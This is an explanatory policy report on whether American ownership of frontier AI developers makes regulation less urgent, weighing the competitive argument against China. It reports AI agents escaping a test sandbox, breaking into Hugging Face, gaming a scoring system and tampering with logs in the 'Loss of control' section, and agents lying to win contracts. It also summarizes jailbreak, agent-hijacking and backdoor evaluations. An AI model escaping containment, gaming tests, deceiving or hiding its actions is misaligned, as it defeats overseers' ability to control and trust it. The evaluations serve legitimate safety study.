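# Does American ownership of leading AI companies make regulation less urgent, and would foreign competitors follow American restraint?

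## What is the argument, and who makes it?

American debates about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often return to competition with China. Many officials and investors argue that strict rules on American companies would give an advantage or business to countries with looser rules, so the United States should regulate lightly or wait. This is the competitive argument. It usually comes with a second claim, that the country has less to fear from the most important AI companies because they are American. Both claims concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese.

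The argument intensified on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay asking the industry to slow down together while safety work caught up. He wrote that one company acting alone would not be enough, and asked for democratic governments to coordinate standards and for negotiations with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

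President Trump responded the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". It was unusual for an industry's leaders to ask for restraint and for the government to refuse on the grounds that it would make the industry less competitive. Trump also found the request unusual, and asked on social media when business leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

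### Four premises

"Whoever wins AI wins" combines several claims. They are easier to test separately, because a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Supporters of each claim usually draw a particular conclusion from it.

1. The nationality premise: an American frontier developer is less dangerous to the United States than an equally capable foreign one. Conclusion: rules for American developers are less urgent.
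2. The lead premise: strict rules would cost the United States its lead, meaning the months by which the best American models are ahead of the best foreign ones. Conclusion: strict rules would leave the country less safe than light ones.
3. The relocation premise: strict rules would push companies, staff, investment or computing into looser jurisdictions. Conclusion: the country would lose the industry and keep the danger, now beyond the reach of its law.
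4. The no-matching premise: rivals would not adopt comparable limits because of American restraint, or in return for it. Conclusion: unilateral restraint, with no promise from anyone else, would achieve nothing.

None of these conclusions follows from its own premise alone.

The claim that American ownership makes regulation less urgent rests on a comparison with Chinese companies, but a government deciding whether to regulate also needs to know how large the danger from American companies is. American airlines are inspected even though a hostile air force would be more dangerous. The claim also assumes that most of the danger comes from the aims of whoever owns the system. If a good part of it comes from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, the operators' nationality may matter little.

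Politicians press the conclusion about safety hardest, and it needs the most support. It depends on the lead premise, the nationality premise and the no-matching premise. The nationality premise is needed because losing first place makes Americans less safe only if a foreign leader is worse for them. The no-matching premise is needed because if China adopted similar limits, both countries would slow down and the gap could stay where it was. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give all three together about a 51% chance, though this estimate is crude because the premises are not really independent. The hardest step is then to show that the harm from the lost months exceeds the harm that the rules would have prevented.

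The argument that regulation would drive AI companies abroad does not depend on the claim that American ownership makes them safe, and the two fit poorly together. A company's ownership (who holds the shares), control (who can decide what it does) and location (where its people and computers are) can be in different countries, so a company that moves its computing abroad can remain American-owned. If American ownership makes a developer safe, the United States would lose jobs and tax revenue from such a move, but not much safety. Anyone who fears the move on security grounds concedes that location and legal reach matter, which supports having some regulation. The relocation argument also assumes that American law stops at the border. A market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells in a country wherever they built the product, would still apply to a developer that left and wanted American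 customers.

The remaining claim is that American restraint achieves nothing if others don't follow. If Chinese developers would reach a dangerous capability some months after American ones, and they continue at the same pace while the Americans pause, the world reaches that capability later by the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lead, a three-month pause delays it by three months, and a year's pause delays it by six. Any pause causes some delay as long as the Americans have a lead. The larger the lead, the longer the possible delay, so claiming a large American lead weakens the argument that restraint is pointless.

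Supporters of the argument worry that, on the same assumptions, a year's pause would leave China six months ahead. Even a three-month pause would halve the American lead. Whether a pause is worth the lost ground depends on what people could do with the time and how bad it would be to come second.

### Who has said what

The argument is older than today's AI companies. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified in the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. They included a prepared answer about breaking up the company, which said that American technology firms were a key asset for the country and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. This answer relied only on the premise about America's lead, and it was meant to counter an antitrust remedy unrelated to safety. The same premise could be used equally well against almost any rule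 on any large American company, so it doesn't settle much without a specific rule and an estimate of how much that rule would hold American companies back.

Vice President JD Vance raised the premise that competitors would not match American restraint in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be slipping from human control, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue while the United States paused, and Americans might then live under Chinese AI. He treated a pause as conceivable but dependent on whether China would pause too, though some readers took his answer as a refusal.

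David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser to Trump, warned on June 8, 2026 that overregulation could erase an American lead of six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Such a short lead supports the premise, since a few months of delay would matter, but it also gives the country little time if it does nothing with the lead.

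Trump had made a bolder version of the argument six days earlier in his executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening section, he credits American leadership to the industry's talent and to the refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". This makes light regulation a cause of the lead rather than only a condition for keeping it. The order offers no evidence for that, and the lead could as easily be due to talent or money.

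Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary and the administration's lead negotiator with China on AI, has made the strongest statements about the stakes. On June 23 he told the Economic Club of New York that China getting ahead was the biggest risk of AI. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, describes this as ranking it above safety and job losses. In early September Bessent went further and warned that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, the second statement would justify accepting any other risk to stay ahead.

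Yet Bessent's position is closer to staying ahead and negotiating than to assuming that China will never follow American restraint. In the same June speech, he said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, which implies that a leader can gain something from talks. On September 16 he told Axios that Washington was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. By November the two governments had a dialogue under way on methods for testing advanced models before release and on communication about serious incidents. It carries no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

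Trump's remarks in Ireland were also more qualified than the headlines suggest. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said "we can put guardrails", without naming any, and acknowledged a need for some regulation. He also said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, a claim missing from the four premises. This could be true if the winner used its position to make AI safer, though Trump did not explain how that would happen. Over the next day or so he took a harder line, calling the fears a hoax and writing that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

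Other Republicans have combined the same two elements. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but also wanted to keep the American edge, which he called a matter of national security. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas stated the nationality premise more plainly: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots" (quoted in Phillips 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*). The preference is easy to share, but it accepts that there will be killer robots. Cruz was working at the time on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI, so even he was not relying on nationality alone.

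Sacks's reply to Amodei differs from the competitive argument, although people often group them together. He objects to the government deciding on a slowdown, and to the motives of the people who ask it to. He called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", an attempt by early leaders to lock in their advantage through rules that hold back newer rivals. Companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down by themselves, he wrote, and stop pretending to need permission. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Sacks said he would support a voluntary slowdown, which would use up the American lead just as fast as a compulsory one of the same length.

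The best-known opponent in Congress is Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who accepts that the lead matters but denies that good rules would make America lose it. In a letter of August 4, which his office published as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner and four colleagues used the lead as an argument for regulation. On June 12 the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, and full access returned only on June 30. The senators argued that sudden, unexplained restrictions like this drive customers to Chinese models, and that clear public standards would keep them. Their most striking evidence is that the shares of one Chinese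 AI company roughly doubled after the suspension, but this is weak support because it is one stock and the letter does not rule out other causes. Another critic of the argument is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to race China and still regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*.

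Warner does accept the competitive argument in some cases, though. In March 2026 he called a proposed moratorium on new data centers "idiocy" that would give China an edge, as Axios reported in *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). His positions are consistent, since a senator can think that a testing requirement would do almost no harm to American competitiveness and that a construction ban would do a great deal. The argument as usually stated doesn't account for that difference.

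### Five kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers at least five things: transparency duties, liability, pre-release testing, licensing and a halt. They require very different amounts of time and money from developers, and American law already includes some of them.

Transparency duties require developers to publish how they manage risks and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. States have led in imposing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE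 Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The competitive argument barely applies to these laws. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and writing reports takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training a model. It also matters little whether Chinese companies publish similar reports, because the public and the authorities learn what these reports contain either way. A better objection is that developers may face many different state laws at once. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

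Liability makes a developer pay after its product does harm. Some liability already exists without any AI statute. Sacks himself wrote that companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Congress could extend it. A bill that Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in July would let survivors sue when someone uses their likeness to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The cost of liability falls mostly on developers whose products cause damage, so a careful company loses less. But the competitive argument partly applies here, because a court can collect from an American company far more easily than from a foreign one. Open-weight models are an even harder case, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters.

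Federal pre-release testing, in which someone examines a model before the public gets it, is voluntary. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the order amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

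Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii want testing to be compulsory, and they introduced a bill on September 24 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The following week, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Such a rule would delay a model's release but not development, because the developer can train the next model while testers examine the current one. The public quarrel mostly skips this distinction, though how much the rule would reduce the lead depends on it. A delayed release still means lost sales, and the losses can grow if the testers are slow or the standard is vague.

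Licensing goes further, because a developer cannot proceed until an agency approves. Hickenlooper's comparison with airplanes suggests licensing, since a new airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models anyway, under export controls, the laws that limit what foreign buyers can get. Garekar says it used export controls because there were no AI-specific safety laws to use. A government that can switch off a model for eighteen days, for reasons it does not publish, has something close to a licensing power without the procedure. The lead premise is persuasive here, because a refusal has no fixed length and a company cannot plan around it. For the same reason, the August letter asks for published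 criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

A halt stops development, or something development needs, until a condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed pausing AI development until Congress can create an oversight agency. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York also introduced the bill that Warner attacked in March, which would pause new data center construction nationwide until safeguards are in place. All the competitive premises count against a long halt by one country. The lead shrinks every month, companies have their strongest reason to leave, and the result depends heavily on what China does in the meantime.

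Trump's answer in September best fits that last case, but Amodei had asked for a slowdown coordinated by several companies and governments, with negotiations with China as part of the plan, rather than unilateral restraint. Applied to that proposal, "China would not follow" is a forecast of how the negotiations would end. The forecast may be good, but Bessent's willingness to open talks suggests that the administration did not consider the outcome settled.

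## Which dangers from AI depend on the developer's nationality?

American and Chinese models differ in many ways besides their origin, so testing whether the developer's nationality matters requires holding those other differences constant. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company built identical models. Some of the harms these models could do to Americans would depend heavily on which company built them, while others would hardly depend on it.

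Few people in Washington worry about a French or Canadian developer. The premise that nationality matters is about companies that answer to a hostile government, and it is most convincing where that government would have something to gain from the model.

### Espionage and sabotage

Spying is the danger that most clearly depends on the developer's nationality. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. A Chinese developer that received such a demand for its users' conversations would have to comply and could not tell the users. The law leaves unclear whether a company must also alter its product. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China would never ask its companies to spy on other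 countries. But foreign customers can't verify that assurance, and a Chinese company has no independent court in which to contest a demand.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government require companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A company can challenge an order in court, and the government may not target Americans. The two laws are therefore very different for an American user, but a user in Brazil has less reason to find American ownership reassuring.

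The Supreme Court accepted the concern about Chinese law in *TikTok v. Garland*. On January 17, 2025, it unanimously upheld a statute that made ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Court relied on the government's fear that China could use data from TikTok's roughly 170 million American users to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. The government did not have to prove that China had already done so, because the Court thought it reasonable to infer that China might. The government also argued that China could covertly manipulate what Americans watched, but the Court did not need to rely on that argument because it found that Congress would have passed the law to protect the data alone.

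The remedy resembles the test of the two identical models, since the same app could keep operating under a different owner. But TikTok also objected that other companies collect similar data, and the Court answered that Congress may address a problem one part at a time. That answer doesn't settle how dangerous the other companies are. The decision supports extra rules for companies under a hostile government's control, but gives no reason to regulate other companies less.

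Its reasoning applies to a chatbot that a Chinese company runs on its own servers, perhaps even more than to TikTok, because people paste contracts, computer code and medical histories into chatbots. It applies poorly to an open-weight model, because someone who downloads the parameters and runs them on a computer in the United States, as a growing number of American firms do, sends no data to China.

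Sabotage is more worrying from a Chinese developer than from an American one, because China's government has a motive for it and the means to insist on it. A developer could train a model to write insecure code when a particular trigger appears. Anyone who downloaded the model would get the hidden flaw too, and a buyer could not rule it out by inspecting the model's billions of numbers. So far the greater worry about Chinese developers is an inference from motive. The US government's main testing center for AI is responsible for looking for such backdoors, but its July 2026 report on a leading Chinese model describes no test for them.

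### Censorship and propaganda

That testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison.

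Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. It asked politically sensitive questions and measured how many of the party's talking points the answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it found very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

Nationality best explains this result. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and an American company selling the same product at home would have no reason to train it that way. Most Americans would use the model in English, where the rate was low, but those who used it in Chinese would encounter a much higher rate. Beijing could also press the developer to make a later version worse in English, which is the same concern about future pressure that the U.S. government raised about TikTok.

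### Weak safeguards

The most quoted evidence for the nationality premise concerns safeguards, and it is harder to interpret. In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

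These gaps are large. But DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, and the companies also spend different amounts on safety. Either difference, rather than nationality, could explain the gaps.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models, helps a little to separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. It is open-weight like DeepSeek's models, but CAISI's headline figures pool it with the closed models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the American models' compliance under jailbreaks at between 5% and 12%. If that test included gpt-oss, an American company had released an open-weight model that resisted most of these prompts, and openness can't be the whole explanation. We still couldn't separate the effect of safety budgets from that of nationality.

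Newer tests weaken the link between a developer's nationality and its models' vulnerability to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks in each situation and never hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system invented new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The 2025 and 2026 tests differ, as do DeepSeek and Z.ai, but a Chinese company had largely fixed a weakness that many people thought was typical of Chinese models. American models were vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models,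 and every model was hijacked at least once.

GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing dangerous requests. It turned down most openly malicious questions about hacking, but refused none of ten requests to develop a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

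This comparison favored the Americans. CAISI tested their closed models as the public gets them, including any separate filters the developer had placed around the model, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding any. This is the right way to test what happens when a customer hosts the model, though CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might give different results. Testing whether Chinese engineers build weaker safeguards than American engineers would require comparing open-weight models from both countries, with similar abilities and similar spending on safety.

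Money probably explains some of the difference. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, while OpenAI took in more than $10 billion that year. A company of Z.ai's size can't pay for the same safety staff, whatever its nationality.

CAISI is also not neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The center has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among its current duties. This is a reason to scrutinize the center's choice of comparisons, but not to discard its numbers. CAISI also publicized how well GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, which an evaluator determined to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have done.

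Nationality may still matter indirectly, through what Chinese companies choose to publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026, and found safety results available at launch for only nine of the releases (about 1%). *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) points out that the count covers only published results, so the companies may have run tests without publishing them. The count also leaves out American developers, so it doesn't allow a comparison, and it includes years when models could do much less damage. It shows that outsiders know little about how Chinese developers test their models, but not that the developers test little.

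The safeguard results mostly reflect whether a model's weights are open and how much effort went into its safeguards. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, wherever the model was developed. The danger correlates with nationality for now because Chinese developers tend to release strong models openly. A rule aimed at the danger would also have to cover American open-weight models.

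### Criminal misuse

Criminals care whether a model is capable and whether anyone will stop them from using it. American models are more dangerous on the first count. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, then Moonshot's latest model, through a simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. The testers had switched off the filters around the American models to measure raw ability.

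On the second count, the Chinese models are worse because they are open. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, somewhat different test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's own comparison, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 14%. If that result is representative, a criminal may be better off using GLM-5.3 without supervision than using an American model through an account that could be closed at any time.

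Foreign criminals and spies use American models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers eight months of operations that it detected and disrupted. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, Chen (2026) says the purposes of these operations included hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons. Chen's summary does not name the countries involved.

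Hostile users gained access to Claude despite its American ownership. It helped that Anthropic ran the model itself, watched for abuse and cut off abusive users. A Chinese company with a closed model could do the same, though it might be less willing to help the FBI afterwards and might not report a customer who worked for the Chinese government. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, it would still be an American company but would lose most of its ability to intervene.

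### Loss of control

The most serious known incident of this kind happened at an American company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks when agents running on them escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack it. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

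The outside groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They found that within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test. The agents then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) over a week.

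The incident did little direct damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. He estimates that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. The forecast comes from the head of a competing company, and others may think the timing too early. But Amodei does not present the problem as unique to OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, and METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

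Different ownership probably would not have changed what happened. The agents were trying to get a high score. Their attack did not serve the aims of OpenAI's shareholders or the American government, and its target was also an American company. A Chinese developer that trained and tested the same models in the same way should expect the same behavior.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have similar tendencies. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes an experiment in which, to win a simulated business contract, agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities, then lied again when told to retry. Reuters counted at least 20 studies of this kind, but found no evidence that Chinese agents had escaped their operators' control as American ones had. This doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer, because their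 models are less capable and the companies might not announce an escape.

The developer's nationality affects this danger most clearly through disclosure. OpenAI published an investigation and let outsiders examine the evidence. A Chinese company might have done neither, and the American government would have little power to make it. Having the developer in the United States is therefore an advantage, but a much smaller one if the government doesn't use its power to require disclosure from American companies.

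### Military use, and whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Military use depends on the developer's nationality almost by definition. The Chinese armed forces can use a powerful model built by a Chinese company, but they mostly can't use one that an American company keeps on its own servers. Nationality matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

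Supporters of the competitive argument often grant that American AI could go wrong, but reply that a rival's control of powerful AI would be worse than an accident at home. Amodei, who wants more regulation, accepts a version of this. He argues that democracies should slow down only as much as their lead allows, and agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He says projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If those projects avoided an accident, he adds, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

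The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Amodei describes the OpenAI incident at length and asks every frontier company to act as though it had happened to them. American companies may well be more careful than Chinese ones, but "carefully preventing" overstates how well they are doing.

The second reason is the stronger one. A one-party state with a decisive military advantage would face very few of the checks on an elected government, such as courts, a free press and the next election. Even a small chance of that outcome deserves a lot of weight. In *The Race to What*, an essay in a newsletter on AI and education, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he shows it. A country can be ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics, or ahead in both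 for only a month. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, which a higher benchmark score doesn't supply. A lead would matter if it created a specific gap, such as the ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American defenses could not detect or repair.

Amodei could reply that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, which is the other reason for slowing down. If each improvement speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow until factories and soldiers mattered much less. This is the best available argument that a lead in AI models could bring military domination. But it is also the situation in which developers are most likely to lose control, so anyone who fears a Chinese lead for this reason should fear an American accident at least as much. Bauschard similarly objects that Amodei expects AI to become hard to control, yet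 assumes in the passage on China that it will obey its government.

A large American lead has dangers of its own. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or the American projects before the advantage became permanent.

Bauschard asks for more proof than governments usually require before acting on defense. The Supreme Court let Congress act against TikTok on a reasonable inference, and Amodei offers roughly that. But the same standard should then apply to loss of control, where the evidence already includes an actual break-in.

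Suppose the reply is right that Chinese domination would be ten times as bad as a catastrophic accident at an American company. Whether a given rule is worth having would still depend on how much it changes the chance of each. If it cut the chance of the accident by two percentage points, it would be worth having unless it raised the chance of Chinese domination by more than 0.2 points. A long halt might well raise it that much, but a duty to report incidents almost certainly would not. The factor of ten is also too high for the worst accidents. A network of agents that nobody could shut down would not stay "at home", and if it ended in human extinction, no government's victory could be worse.

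### Consumers and workers

A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice does the same damage wherever its developer is registered, and so does software that takes an accountant's job. American ownership does make lawsuits easier, and it keeps more of the profits and tax revenue in the country. Congress could spend that revenue on retraining or benefits.

The table compares an American and a Chinese developer of the same model, from the point of view of someone living in the United States.

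| Danger | Worse if the developer is Chinese? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| State espionage | Yes, much worse if the company hosts the model | Where the model runs |
| Sabotage | Yes | Whether buyers can detect hidden flaws |
| Censorship and propaganda | Yes | The language people use |
| Military use by a rival | Yes, much worse for closed models | Open weights, industrial capacity |
| Weak safeguards | Somewhat, mostly indirectly | Open weights, spending on safety |
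| Criminal misuse | Slightly | Capability, open weights, monitoring of users |
| Loss of control | Slightly, through less disclosure | Capability, training, containment |
| Harm to consumers and workers | Slightly | Product design, liability, domestic policy |

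## Does American ownership do the work of regulation?

An American developer has to obey American courts and agencies, and most of its managers live where American police can arrest them. Washington can therefore do a lot to punish OpenAI or Anthropic after an accident, but it can do much less to prevent one. New rules add little if the threat of punishment already makes the companies careful enough.

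### What Washington can do without a new law

The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to take care in advance. A judge can also order a company to stop something before it does damage, but the person asking must usually show that a specific injury is likely, which is hard when nobody outside the company has seen the model. American courts are still deciding how far product liability covers AI software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead after her son's suicide, but the parties settled before trial. The European Union goes further by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*), which means a victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness.

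Criminal law mainly deters people who intend harm. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody at the company had told them to. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". Even so, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that management had committed a crime.

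The government can also refuse to buy unsafe products. This works before harm occurs, but the money involved is small compared with a leading company's revenue. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million, about 0.3% of the company's annualized revenue as of August 2026. That revenue was $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

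The Pentagon has also used its buying power against a developer that limited how its model could be used. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked the blacklist in August, but Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation in another court, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government can use its buying power for whatever it wants, which may not be safety.

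The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about supplies for national defense, gives the president wider powers. President Biden used its information-gathering section in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The act probably can't support much more than reporting. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the act's information powers exist to find weak points in supply chains, and that a president would struggle to use them to compel testing before release. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research group LawAI, is more favorable to Biden's use of the act but concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would need new legislation. Most of the act's powers were also due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress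 renewed them (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

Amodei called for a joint slowdown and wanted an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss it. Section 708 of the act already lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI lists an agreement to pause or pace the growth of training runs among the possible uses. Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the act, so Trump could protect a coordinated slowdown without waiting for Congress.

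Export controls are the fastest tool. The June order against Anthropic's models was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a license. The Commerce Department did not consult other agencies first, and a senior official told Congress in July that it did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Its legal basis is doubtful. Export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Claude never sees the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the same rules exempt compiled software from the restriction on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even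 though skilled engineers can reconstruct the original code from it.

Export law is also aimed at foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using both models throughout. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. But it would not stop American staff from training or testing a dangerous model in their offices. The Hugging Face break-in began in that kind of internal test.

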